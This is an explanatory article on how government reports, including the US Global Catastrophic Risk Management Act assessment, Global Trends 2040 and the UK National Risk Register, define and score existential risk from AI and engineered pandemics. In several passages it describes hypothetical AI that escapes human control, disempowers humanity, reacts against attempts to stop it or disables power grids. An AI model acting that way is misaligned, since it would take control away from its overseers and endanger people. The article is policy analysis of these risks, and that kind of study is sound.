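# Government assessments of existential risk from AI and biotechnology

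## What counts as an existential risk, and which official documents assess it

Existential risk is the chance of an outcome that ends humanity. Some definitions also include outcomes that people survive but that permanently ruin their prospects. Global catastrophic risk, a broader category, is the chance of an event that seriously harms or sets back civilization worldwide, whether or not people recover. Nuclear war and asteroid impacts are older examples, and official studies of catastrophe now also cover newer ones from artificial intelligence and biotechnology.

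The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into academic use in 2002. It entered American law in 2022, when Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill and ordered the Department of Homeland Security to assess such risks. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, did this for the department in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which covers AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Other governments discuss some of the same risks in quite different kinds of documents, and officials do not all mean the same thing by "existential".

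### Extinction, or something short of it

In the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* (2022), which now holds the Act's definitions, Congress defines existential risk narrowly, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress attached no death toll to either. A third definition, of "global catastrophic and existential threats", is looser still, since the failure of critical infrastructure is enough to meet it. A Senate draft included human extinction in this third definition, but the enacted text does not.

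Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes outcomes other than extinction. *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect (one person, a group or everybody) and by whether the victims can endure the outcome. The thinning of the ozone layer is his example of a global risk that people could endure. An existential risk is global and "terminal", a term he also applies to some outcomes that are not fatal. For one person, a lifetime prison sentence is terminal because the prisoner can no longer lead anything like the life they hoped for. The same idea applied to the whole species gives the second half of his definition, an outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He kept that half when he restated the concept in *Existential Risk* (2013). Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, followed him in *The Precipice* (2020), which counts a world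 locked for ever under totalitarian rule as an existential catastrophe.

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) published two definitions of existential risk in 2023. *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, a study of AI and biotechnology that the Simon Institute, a Swiss policy organisation, delivered at UNDRR's request, covers extinction and "the irreversible end of development", as quoted by Willis and colleagues. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note, covers extinction and "the irreversible collapse of society worldwide". Collapse is the stricter criterion, because human development could end while society continues to function.

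Whether losing control of AI counts as an existential risk depends on the definition. Specialists use "loss of control" for a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. If this lasted but hardly anybody died, farms and hospitals would keep working, but humans would have no further say in where their civilization was heading. Under Bostrom's definition, this would be an existential catastrophe, and his examples include a "badly programmed" superintelligence. It would probably also be one under the first UNDRR study's wording, if "development" means people directing their own affairs. Whether it would be one under the briefing note's wording is doubtful, since nothing would have collapsed. Under the Act it would not be existential, because the species would survive, though it could well qualify as a global catastrophe.

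The RAND team recognized the difficulty and interpreted the statute broadly. Willis and colleagues point out that extinction itself is hard to define. Some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain, and some theorists would say that humans who had lost their free will to a manipulative power were no longer humanity in the sense that matters. The team therefore assessed damage to ecosystems, institutions and human capabilities as well as deaths, and it lists "human disempowerment" among the possible results of AI. This seems a sensible way to carry out the order, but the broader interpretation is the team's own, and the definition Congress wrote is still about extinction.

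For pandemics, the definitions differ on whether a permanent collapse counts. A pandemic that killed 99 per cent of eight billion people would leave about 80 million alive. Under the Act it would be existential only if those survivors later died out, whereas Bostrom's definition would also include it if they never rebuilt.

Philosophers have criticized both approaches. Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that "extinction" alone is not an adequate definition, because humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only because the universe runs down, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out early. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the research field, argues that anyone who defines existential risk by lost value has to decide what is valuable, and so ties the subject to one group's ideals. A civil-protection ministry has good reason to avoid that decision, and the narrow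 definition lets it do so. But that definition also puts a permanent disaster with few deaths in the lesser category. A forecaster's probability of "existential catastrophe" therefore measures something different from a probability of "extinction", and the two are likely to differ more for AI than for disease.

Global catastrophic risk poses a different problem, which is where to set the minimum level of harm. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review written for UNDRR, Sundaram and Mani (2025) trace three thresholds through the literature: 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses, then the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, then a quarter. At today's population, the second threshold is about eighty times the first in deaths. Covid-19 killed somewhere between 7 and 20 million people, so it may or may not meet the first threshold on deaths, and it falls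 far short of the second. The 1918 influenza killed 5.4 per cent of humanity on the highest estimate, which meets the first threshold but not the second. Cancer kills roughly 10 million people every year, but it is not what people mean by a global catastrophic risk. Willis and colleagues infer that the definition must refer to a new and fairly sudden event, yet they also want it to cover slow harm, such as the gradual spread of AI through critical infrastructure.

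According to Sundaram and Mani, a widely accepted definition of a global catastrophic biological risk is an event in which a biological agent, whether natural, deliberately released or escaped from a laboratory, leads to a sudden disaster that governments and companies together cannot control. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. Stauffer and colleagues borrowed the idea for global catastrophes in general. Because it requires a sudden disaster, it suits a fast epidemic better than a slow erosion of human authority.

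### Likelihood, consequence and the missing record

Planners define risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths both come to ten expected deaths, which gives planners a starting point for comparing them. This calculation is not much use for extinction, because the result depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of losing eight billion people is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, but if it is one in a thousand, the expected loss is eight million.

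Scientists can estimate the probability of some natural disasters from past events. Geologists have found enough traces of past supereruptions for Willis and colleagues to give a yearly chance of 0.000067, or one eruption in about 15,000 years, which is roughly 0.7 per cent over a century. An event that has never happened leaves no such traces. A danger might exist for fifty years, about the age of genetic engineering, without producing a catastrophe. If the yearly chance was constant, that record would rule out only yearly chances above about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. A yearly chance of 6 per cent would make a catastrophe almost certain over a century. It is also unsafe to assume a constant chance for a technology that changes every year. Human extinction poses a further problem, because nobody would survive to record it.

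Emergency planners commonly separate threats, which come from an adversary, from hazards, which do not, such as an earthquake or a virus that passes from animals to people. An adversary chooses the time and target and changes the plan when the defences change. Planners can ask how often a hazard happens, but for a threat it is more useful to ask who wants to carry it out and who is able to, and the answers can change within months.

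Sources use "threat" and "hazard" inconsistently. The U.S. Code calls asteroids and supervolcanoes "threats", while Stauffer and colleagues use "hazard" for any process or human activity that may cause harm, including armed conflict. An engineered pandemic, meaning one caused by a pathogen that people have deliberately modified or made, could count as either, because the release may be an attack or an accident. An AI system out of control fits neither category well. There may be no human enemy, but the system might react to attempts to stop it, unlike an earthquake.

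Analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" when experts cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes, or cannot defend the probabilities they give. Willis and colleagues put AI-enabled catastrophe in this category. They also found little evidence with which to assess the risk of a pandemic that starts from a laboratory accident or an engineered pathogen. They caution that low confidence in an estimate means only that the estimate could easily change, not that the probability is low.

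When data are lacking, assessors usually turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability judgements from specialists. Willis and colleagues expected it to fall short for very new or poorly understood risks, and for their assessment as a whole they preferred to describe how each catastrophe might unfold. For UNDRR, Stauffer and colleagues used a related but looser method. They asked specialists which of 302 catalogued hazards could escalate to a global scale, and drew on 254 responses, a literature review and two rounds of consultation to identify ten, including deadly pandemics. The specialists could not have selected AI because they were working from a catalogue that did not seem to include AI-related hazards. The team added AI separately, as a "transformative process" that could create or amplify other dangers.

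### Four kinds of document

Governments publish their judgements about catastrophe in four main forms, and each has its own purpose and readers.

| Kind | Usual author | Time horizon | Intended readers | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight report | Intelligence, defence or science officials | Often about 20 years | Ministers, strategists, the public | Advisory |
| National risk register | A central office for emergency planning | Two to five years in the United Kingdom | Emergency planners, businesses, the public | Varies by country; government policy in the United Kingdom |
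| Assessment ordered by law | The department that the law names, often with contractors | Set for each assessment; 30 years for the American one | The legislature | The law compels the assessment, not agreement with it |
| Specialist technical assessment | Scientific agencies, testing institutes, expert panels | From present capabilities to a few years ahead | Ministries, regulators, developers | Usually advisory |

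A foresight report is an official study of possible futures. It usually draws on trends and scenarios and gives no probabilities. The best-known series is *Global Trends*, from the National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies. The series began in the late 1990s, and according to Willis and colleagues, the council first described existential risk in the 2021 edition, which looks ahead to 2040. Foresight reports can cover almost any danger because they don't have to quantify it or plan for it.

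A national risk register is a government's published list of possible emergencies, each scored for likelihood and impact. The scores usually apply to a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version of a risk that planners judge plausible after excluding very unlikely extremes. This rule is practical for a flood or a power cut, but human extinction is about as extreme as an outcome can be. A register may therefore rank a pandemic near the top of its list and still leave out the version that could cause human extinction.

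Registers also tend to focus on acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. Governments that use the distinction assess chronic risks, which are continuing long-term challenges, separately. An engineered pandemic would be acute. AI could plausibly be either, depending on whether officials picture a single incident or years of growing dependence.

The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to deliver a report to specified committees of Congress within one year and another every ten years. It does not require anyone to agree with the conclusions. RAND's assessment includes a notice that its results do not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion or policy, so calling its findings "the view of the US government" overstates their status. Some official assessments of catastrophe are national rather than global. The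 Federal Emergency Management Agency's, for example, covers the gravest dangers to the United States and measures their effects within the country.

Specialist technical assessments are the narrowest of the four and usually the most detailed. A body with scientific expertise examines one danger closely. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, tests what advanced AI models can do. A central measure in this work is uplift, the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from using an AI system, compared with other available tools. A model that repeats what any textbook contains may sound alarming but provide almost no uplift. These tests can show what a system enables today, but estimating the chance of a catastrophe from them requires further assumptions about who would use the system and what would stop them.

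Some of these documents have classified counterparts. The British register is the public version of the secret National Security Risk Assessment. Public versions probably omit the most about deliberate attacks, where much of the evidence concerns the plans and abilities of particular adversaries. Willis and colleagues used only unclassified, non-sensitive literature. When a public document has little on the deliberate release of a pathogen, an outside reader usually cannot tell whether officials know little or have chosen to publish little.

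## How foresight reports describe runaway AI and engineered pandemics

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) is the seventh edition of a series published every four years from 1997, early in each American administration. *Global Trends 2040* names runaway AI and engineered pandemics as existential risks, but covers both in a single short paragraph of its more than 140 pages. The coverage is brief largely because of how the council prepared the report.

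### From trends to scenarios

The council's Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the report, began by reviewing earlier editions for lessons. It then gathered data, commissioned research and consulted academics, high school students in Washington, business leaders in Asia and environmental groups in South America, among others. It revised the drafts after comments from inside and outside the council.

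The analysis starts with four "structural forces": demographics, the environment, economics and technology. The council chose these partly because it could project them with reasonable confidence from available data. The analysis then turns to "emerging dynamics", the ways societies, states and the international system might respond to these forces. The council warns that this part is less certain because it depends on human choices. The report ends with five scenarios for 2040.

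A scenario of this kind is a short history written from an imagined future. The council chose three large uncertainties: how severe global challenges become, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritize. It then worked out a coherent story for each of five sets of answers. Each story describes the world in 2040 and then explains how it came about. The council gives no odds for the scenarios and offers them to "widen the aperture", not as predictions.

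The preference for forces that can be projected strongly affects how the report treats extreme risks. Demography suits the method best, since nearly everyone who will be an adult in 2040 was already alive in 2021, and the council reports moderate confidence in its 20-year projections of population growth and median age. It has less confidence in its income projections but still publishes them, including a rise in GDP per head in Latin America and the Caribbean from 13,400 dollars in 2020 to 18,900 in 2040. There are no comparable figures to project for runaway AI or engineered pandemics, so the report could include them only as the premise of a scenario or as an aside, and it mentions them as an aside.

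### Four sentences in the technology chapter

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* ends its technology chapter with a short passage on existential risks. The council writes that technological advances may increase the number of existential threats, which "could damage life on a global scale", and that technology helps both to create such risks and to mitigate them. Its examples are runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. The council calls these low-probability, high-impact events that are difficult to forecast and expensive to prepare for, but adds that identifying them and planning mitigation in advance can provide some resilience.

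The council calls the four "anthropomorphic" risks, presumably meaning "anthropogenic", or caused by people. The slip is small, but it may mean that few reviewers read the passage closely. The wording is also loose in a more important way, because damage to life on a global scale is a much lower bar than extinction, and a lower one than Bostrom's permanent loss of potential. Covid-19 arguably meets it, and it is closer to what Congress defined a year later as global catastrophic risk.

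The council's only judgement of likelihood in the passage is "low-probability", and it gives no number, period or argument for it. Over the two decades that the report covers, a yearly chance of one in 10,000 comes to about 0.2 per cent, and one in a hundred comes to about 18 per cent. Many people would call either yearly chance low, but the two would justify very different amounts of preparation. The council also uses the same phrase for nuclear war, for which the weapons have existed for decades, and for runaway AI, which might depend on systems that nobody had built.

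The report opens with a quotation from Sherman Kent, who founded the Office of National Estimates and did more than most to expose this problem. In 1951 American analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. He then proposed numerical ranges for such terms.

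In the rest of the chapter, the council expects AI to benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040. The harms it discusses are unemployment, loss of privacy, biased or opaque decisions, and unintended military escalation. A chart includes artificial general intelligence, a possible future system that would match or exceed a human's understanding and capacity to learn, with a note that its emergence and capability are unclear. The council does not explain how such a system might run away or what people could do if it did.

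The National Intelligence Council covers biological risks in slightly more detail than runaway AI. A table of ten applications of biotechnology lists the potential for weapons or accidental misuse as a risk of synthetic organisms. In a separate discussion of terrorism, the Council expects most attackers to keep using small arms and improvised explosives, but it also expects terrorists to seek weapons of mass destruction and thinks biotechnology and AI may give them new methods. A reader could combine these passages into a rough account of how a deliberate outbreak might begin, but there isn't enough material for a similar account of runaway AI.

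### The five futures

None of the five scenarios, which are meant to explore what could happen, includes any of the four named risks: runaway AI, an engineered pandemic, nuclear war, or an attack with nanotechnology weapons.

| Scenario | The world in 2040 | Part that technology plays | Part that disease plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | The United States and its allies lead an economic boom | AI and biotechnology help to drive growth | The success of Covid-19 vaccines encourages joint research |
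| A World Adrift | Major powers ignore international rules | It fails to provide solutions | A slow vaccine rollout prolongs Covid-19 |
| Competitive Coexistence | The United States and China trade and compete | Innovation lulls leaders into delay on climate | Recovery from Covid-19 is slow |
| Separate Silos | Closed economic and security blocs | AI helps some states to adapt | Health threats are one reason why states raise barriers |
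| Tragedy and Mobilization | The European Union and China lead a coalition for reform | States and companies invest in food, climate and health technology | Covid-19 has shaped the generation that demands change |

The council does use the words "existential threat" in the last of these, where the threat is a famine. In the early 2030s, warmer and more acidic oceans ruin major fisheries, changes in rainfall cut grain harvests, and hoarding makes the shortages worse. Thousands of people die in three days of violence in Philadelphia after rumours about bread. Green parties then win elections in Europe, China joins an aid campaign, and a new Human Security Council expels members that break their commitments. Humanity never comes close to dying out, and in the story the disaster makes cooperation possible.

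There are decent reasons for leaving out extinction, but they do not justify leaving out lesser versions of the same dangers. The council's three questions are about how states behave, so they do not apply to a world without states or people. A history written from 2040 also requires that someone survive until then. A modified virus that escaped from a laboratory and killed 50 million people would have fitted the format as well as the famine did, and so would an AI system that disabled the power grids of several countries before engineers regained control.

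### Earlier editions and other governments

The series covered natural pandemics well before 2021. *Global Trends 2030* (2012) included a severe pandemic among its "black swans", rare events that would be especially disruptive. For the next edition, *Global Trends Paradox of Progress* (2017), the National Intelligence Council talked to more than 2,500 people in over 35 countries, according to Intelligence Community News' *National Intelligence Council releases Global Trends report*. The 2017 edition used several time horizons and aimed to show sudden discontinuities as well as slow shifts. One of its three scenarios, "Islands", describes a pandemic in 2023, three years after the real one began, that reduces travel and slows trade.

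The 2017 edition therefore described a pandemic in more detail, with a date and consequences, than the 2021 edition described an engineered one. New technology also figures in the 2017 scenario "Islands", but Wiener Zeitung's *Düstere Prognose für die Weltlage* summarizes its effect as upheaval in the labour market and world trade, not systems escaping human control.

The pandemic warnings are weaker evidence that the series worked than its admirers claim. QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a reposted opinion column, praises earlier editions for identifying global pandemics "presciently". But a series that describes enough possibilities over twenty years will describe some that come true, and a fair count would have to include the ones that did not. Epidemiologists had also been warning of a respiratory pandemic for decades, so the council was passing on a well-established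 concern, whereas no comparable record existed for AI.

Britain's Ministry of Defence publishes a similar report, *Global Strategic Trends*, whose 2024 edition looks out to 2055 and also starts from long-run drivers such as demography, climate and technology. Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, instead listed 35 possible disruptions in *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) and ranked them by asking officials and outside experts to judge the likelihood, impact and timing of each. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" reached the top ten, and the full list also includes "Homemade bioweapons go viral". The AI title suggests loss of control, but its description is mostly about AI spreading faster than regulators and the public can follow.

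A ranking is more useful to a planner than a bare list, but readers can easily mistake survey results of this kind for probabilities. In *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) polled 447 strategists and foresight specialists for the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, and 40 per cent of them foresaw another world war within ten years. If respondents answer yes whenever they think war more likely than not, the average probability they assign to it could be anywhere from about 20 to 70 per cent. Forecasters who estimate the probability of extinction are answering a different question, usually under stricter rules.

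### The cancelled edition

No edition has appeared since 2021. On 20 August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies and houses the council, announced a reorganization that would shrink it by more than 40 per cent. In the accompanying fact sheet, ODNI stated that its director, Tulsi Gabbard, was eliminating the Strategic Futures Group, which Axios also reported in *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and concluded that it violated professional standards of analysis to promote a political agenda at odds with the president's national security priorities.

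The fact sheet contains no example of a violation. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* says former officials gave the *New York Times* a different explanation. They thought the material on climate change had become awkward for an administration that supports fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, denied that the series had ever pursued a political agenda. Outsiders cannot settle the argument without the draft, or find out what the group had written about AI, which had changed enormously since March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT was released.

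In April 2026 the series' home page, *Welcome to Global Trends 2040*, still presented the seventh edition as current. A later administration could revive the series, but not quickly. According to Straight Arrow News, the report takes months of work, and staff have traditionally prepared it under the outgoing president so that it is ready soon after the new one takes office.

The intelligence agencies still publish a yearly survey of threats, as required by statute, but its horizon is much shorter. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has headings for AI and for weapons of mass destruction, but it covers threats "primarily during the next year". That horizon suits an adversary's missile programme better than a danger that might take fifteen years to develop.

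The same reorganization reduced the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, saving about $29 million a year. ODNI argued in its fact sheet that the council already monitored the spread of weapons of mass destruction and that global health was well outside the office's core mission. The office lost its long-range forecasters and much of its dedicated biosecurity staff at the same time.

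### A name without a number or an owner

The paragraph in *Global Trends 2040* would not have helped an official in 2021 who had money for one new programme and had to choose between screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing advanced AI systems. The council does not compare the two risks, mention any warning signs, or give any department the job of watching for them. It does describe preparation as expensive, which if anything is a reason to wait.

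The National Intelligence Council would answer that the report was never meant to assign anyone a task. The council states in the foreword that the report represents neither the coordinated view of the intelligence community nor US policy, and that it does not advocate policy positions. The lack of numbers is also defensible, since runaway AI is a case of deep uncertainty and an unsupported figure might have misled readers more than a vague phrase did.

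Naming a risk in an official document lets other people raise the subject without seeming eccentric. Within weeks, Cung Vu, a visiting fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, wrote a commentary, also called *Global Trends 2040* (2021), that repeated three of the four examples and the case for planning ahead. Three years later, the RAND team cited the passage in its own assessment. Neither is evidence that anyone prepared for these risks, but an idea has to circulate among officials before they can act on it.

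The council's own test for the report is whether it widens readers' thinking, and on runaway AI and engineered pandemics it does so only slightly. The council writes that existential threats "challenge our ability to imagine" their scope and scale. Scenarios are meant to help with that difficulty, but the council used them for famine, trade blocs and rivalry with China, and not for these two threats. A scenario about an AI system out of control would have raised the practical questions of who would notice first, who would have the authority to shut the system down, and whether other governments would believe the explanation. A scenario about a modified virus would have raised similar questions for laboratories and health ministries. Officials could have started on those questions without an estimate of how likely either event was, and the answers would have helped them see which department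 should be responsible for the risk.

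## How a national risk register scores pandemics and AI

Britain's National Risk Register gives each danger a score and a responsible department, which *Global Trends 2040* does not. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of British ministries, published the first edition in 2008. The latest, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios, from rail accidents to a nuclear exchange between other countries. It gives a pandemic one of the two highest combinations of likelihood and harm, but does not score AI.

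The register is based on the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published some pages of that assessment, which show parts of the method in more detail.

### From a scenario to a score

Each risk is assessed by the department or agency that owns it. The health department, for example, owns the pandemic risk. An owner begins by writing the reasonable worst-case scenario. In instructions released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Cabinet Office's emergency planners asked owners for a "challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk", supported by intelligence reports, accurate datasets, historical precedent or similar evidence. Every owner has to describe a bad case so that officials do not compare the best version of one risk with the worst version of another.

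The owner then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within a fixed period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts. Malicious threats can change much more quickly, the UK government explains in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Departments use data, models and expert analysis to estimate the chance of a flood or an epidemic. For an attack, they weigh an adversary's intentions against its abilities and the vulnerability of its likely targets. Both methods produce a percentage, which officials convert to a score from 1 to 5.

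The scores for natural and deliberate outbreaks are less comparable than they look, because the first covers five years and the second covers two. If each type of outbreak had a 1.5 per cent chance of happening in any year, the natural one would have a 7.3 per cent chance over five years and score 4, while the deliberate one would have a 3 per cent chance over two years and score 3. Readers have to correct for this difference before they can make the "like-for-like comparison" that the government says the scale allows.

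Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations. Officials score each from 0 to 5 and combine the results into one figure. According to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences largely determine this overall score. Officials mostly count harm within the United Kingdom, even when the event happens abroad. The impact and likelihood scores are independent. The table shows sample impact thresholds from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) beside the likelihood bands.

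| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The threshold for impact 5 is therefore more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or losses in the tens of billions of pounds. It probably did not change in 2026, because the new edition's "moderate" impact matches level 3 of the 2025 scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes that impact as up to 200 deaths, 400 casualties and hundreds of millions of pounds in losses.

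Panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies, along with specialists inside government, then challenge the risk owner's work. They point out uncertainties, correct information and look for inconsistent scores. Officials also give each score a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that could change the result. In the 2025 edition, lines on each risk's chart show how uncertain its position is, but the main matrix, which most readers will look at first, omits them.

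Scores can change a great deal between editions. The impact score for a failure of the water supply rose from 1, the lowest, in the 2025 matrix to 5 in the 2026 edition. The government attributes the rise to further analysis, which found much more significant effects on essential services than it had expected. The risk had passed through the full procedure in 2025, but its score would still have been a poor guide for a water company setting its priorities. If officials can misjudge burst pipes and failed treatment works by this much, a single score for something that has never happened deserves even less trust.

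### The arithmetic of the pandemic entry

The pandemic scenario starts with a new pathogen that spreads quickly because people have no immunity to it. In the online version of the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office assumes that half the population falls ill and that, of those who fall ill, 4 per cent need hospital care and 2.5 per cent die. In a population of about 67 million, 33.5 million people would fall ill, 1.34 million would need hospital care and 837,500 would die, which officials round to 840,000.

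The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published a page of the classified assessment, and it has the same rates, totals and impact score of 5 as the public register. On this risk, at least, officials had not withheld a worse headline figure. The register's 2025 edition repeats the numbers, and the health department (DHSC) quotes them from that edition in its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*.

For 2026, the government again assumes that up to 50 per cent of people develop symptoms. It rates the likelihood at 5–25 per cent over five years and the impact at 5. The guide to the new edition contains no fatality rate or death toll. If the 2.5 per cent rate still applies, at least 840,000 people would die, or closer to 860,000 based on the present population of about 69 million.

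The scenario is "unmitigated", meaning that officials assume people do not change their behaviour and no government measure slows the spread. In a real epidemic, many people would stay at home before anyone told them to, so these totals are not forecasts. The assumption is still useful to planners, who need to know how many patients and bodies they would have to deal with if everything else failed. The emergency would last at least nine months and might come in several waves.

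The likelihood is harder to interpret. Under the register's rules, it should be the chance of this particular scenario, not of any pandemic. A 5–25 per cent chance in five years means a yearly chance of between 1 and 5.6 per cent. If that stayed constant for a century, the chance of at least one such event would lie between 64 per cent and near certainty. This seems high for a disease that kills 1.25 per cent of the population, because most pandemics since 1900 have been much milder. Perhaps officials estimated the chance of a serious pandemic and attached it to a very severe example. Or perhaps much of the death toll comes from assuming that nobody manages to slow the disease, in which case a less lethal pathogen could cause it. The entry contains no calculation that would show which explanation is right.

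### Attacks and laboratory accidents

The pandemic entry is mainly about natural disease. Officials based it on a respiratory infection because experts think that is the most likely kind of pandemic, judging from those since 1900. An engineered pathogen could reach the public through an attack or an accident, which the register covers elsewhere.

Attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons have three entries, divided by scale. On the 2026 matrix, smaller attacks have an impact of 2 and a likelihood of 5–25 per cent over two years. Medium attacks have an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 1–5 per cent. In 2025 they had an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 5–25 per cent, so officials now appear to think them worse but less likely. Larger attacks have an impact of 5. They are probably in the lowest likelihood band, below 0.2 per cent, because the matrix places them to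 the left of, and so as less likely than, a national power cut, which the government calls a low-likelihood event. In 2025 they shared a square with the power cut, so officials seem to have lowered this likelihood too.

The register's scores don't show how the government rates a biological attack on its own, because the entries combine it with attacks using nerve agents and radioactive material. The government also groups its most sensitive risks by theme and plots their average scores, to avoid revealing information that would help an attacker. That is a fair reason, but averaging obscures the difference that matters most for existential risk, which is that a contagious disease, unlike a chemical release, could keep spreading from person to person after the attack.

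The register gives the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory an impact score of 2 and a likelihood below 0.2 per cent over five years. On the scale for deaths, a score of 2 means between 9 and 40. So the scenario must be a small outbreak that doctors contain. An escape that started a pandemic would belong to a different entry, whose likelihood officials seem to have based on natural disease.

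The government plans for the consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, rather than trying to list every risk. This approach works well for hospitals, which need the same beds and protective equipment whether a virus came from a bat or a laboratory. It works less well for prevention, because laboratory inspections and checks on orders for synthetic DNA reduce the risk from only some causes. A minister deciding how much to spend on them would want to know how the likelihood of a pandemic divides between nature, accident and attack.

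### A top band without an upper limit

The top level of the scale for deaths, level 5, is "more than 1,000", so the pandemic scenario, the death of everybody in the United Kingdom and human extinction would all score 5. Below that level, the upper limit of each band is five times that of the band before it. If officials had continued in the same steps, level 5 would end at 5,000 deaths. The pandemic scenario would then score 9, the death of everybody in the United Kingdom 11, and human extinction 14.

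The effect is already noticeable in the entries on disease. Besides the pandemic, the 2025 edition lists an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease, with up to 2,000 cases and a fatality rate of up to 25 per cent. That would mean up to 500 deaths, which matches the entry's impact score of 4. The two risks are in the same likelihood band and only one step apart on impact, but the pandemic would kill 1,680 times as many people. Water failure has the same likelihood and impact scores as the pandemic, so BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), a commentary from an institute for business continuity specialists, names them together as the most severe risks facing the country.

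The bottom likelihood band has no lower limit either. Its upper limit, a 0.2 per cent chance in five years, comes to almost 4 per cent over a century. Most people would find a 3 per cent chance of human extinction this century alarming, but it would score 1 for likelihood, the same as a chance of one in a billion.

The register does not score extinction, because its reasonable worst-case rule excludes it. A department that wanted to submit a scenario in which a pathogen kills everyone would have no precedent or dataset to support it. The rule is reasonable given the register's purpose. Emergency services, local authorities and businesses use the register to decide how many beds, generators or staff to provide, and an extinction scenario would not help them do that.

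The rule also excludes disasters far smaller than extinction, which is more questionable. Officials accept in the emerging disease entry that a new virus might kill a quarter of the people who catch it, and in the pandemic entry that half the population might fall ill. A disease that did both would kill about 8.4 million people in the United Kingdom, ten times the official worst case, but no scenario combines them. Leaving out the combination may be justified for natural diseases if very lethal ones rarely spread so widely, but it is harder to justify for an engineered pathogen, because somebody might design it to be both very lethal and highly contagious.

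### AI as a chronic risk

The government classes AI as a chronic risk rather than an acute one. Chronic risks last had their own entries in the 2020 register. The classified assessment then stopped covering them, and so did the public version. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that the 2023 edition was the first to feature AI, and that critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond to the dangers. In the 2025 edition, the government acknowledges that AI affects both kinds of risk, but its two examples are harmful misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness.

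The government says it does not score chronic risks because they are "systemic and enduring", which makes the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective. This is plausible for many of them. For example, it makes little sense to estimate the five-year probability of an ageing population, because the population is already ageing and the harm will not occur on a single date.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* examines these risks separately. The government at first treated the work as classified, but published it in July 2025. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science selected 26 risks after consulting experts. For each risk, they reviewed the literature, used existing government scenarios or held workshops to imagine how it might develop, and then mapped its links with other chronic and acute risks. The method is closer to that of *Global Trends 2040*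 than to the register's, and it does not score likelihood or impact.

The document also includes advice for organizations that want to run the same exercise, looking up to twenty years ahead and beyond. It encourages participants not to limit themselves to what seems likely, but warns them against overly dystopian or utopian thinking because the future will probably be a mixture of good and bad. That warning is sensible enough for a workshop, but if applied to extreme risks, it could exclude the same outcomes that the reasonable worst-case rule excludes from the register.

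The four pages on AI are about "frontier" systems, the most capable general-purpose models. They cover biased decisions, deliberate corruption of training data, privacy, disinformation, fraud, child abuse images, cyber attacks and job losses. In the near term, officials expect that easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, could help less sophisticated criminals and other malicious actors. In the longer term, they are uncertain how far AI will displace workers and whether an arms race will make international agreement harder. In a diagram of connections with other risks, they briefly warn that frontier AI may help people design biological weapons. None of the scenarios involves people losing control of an AI system or AI causing human extinction.

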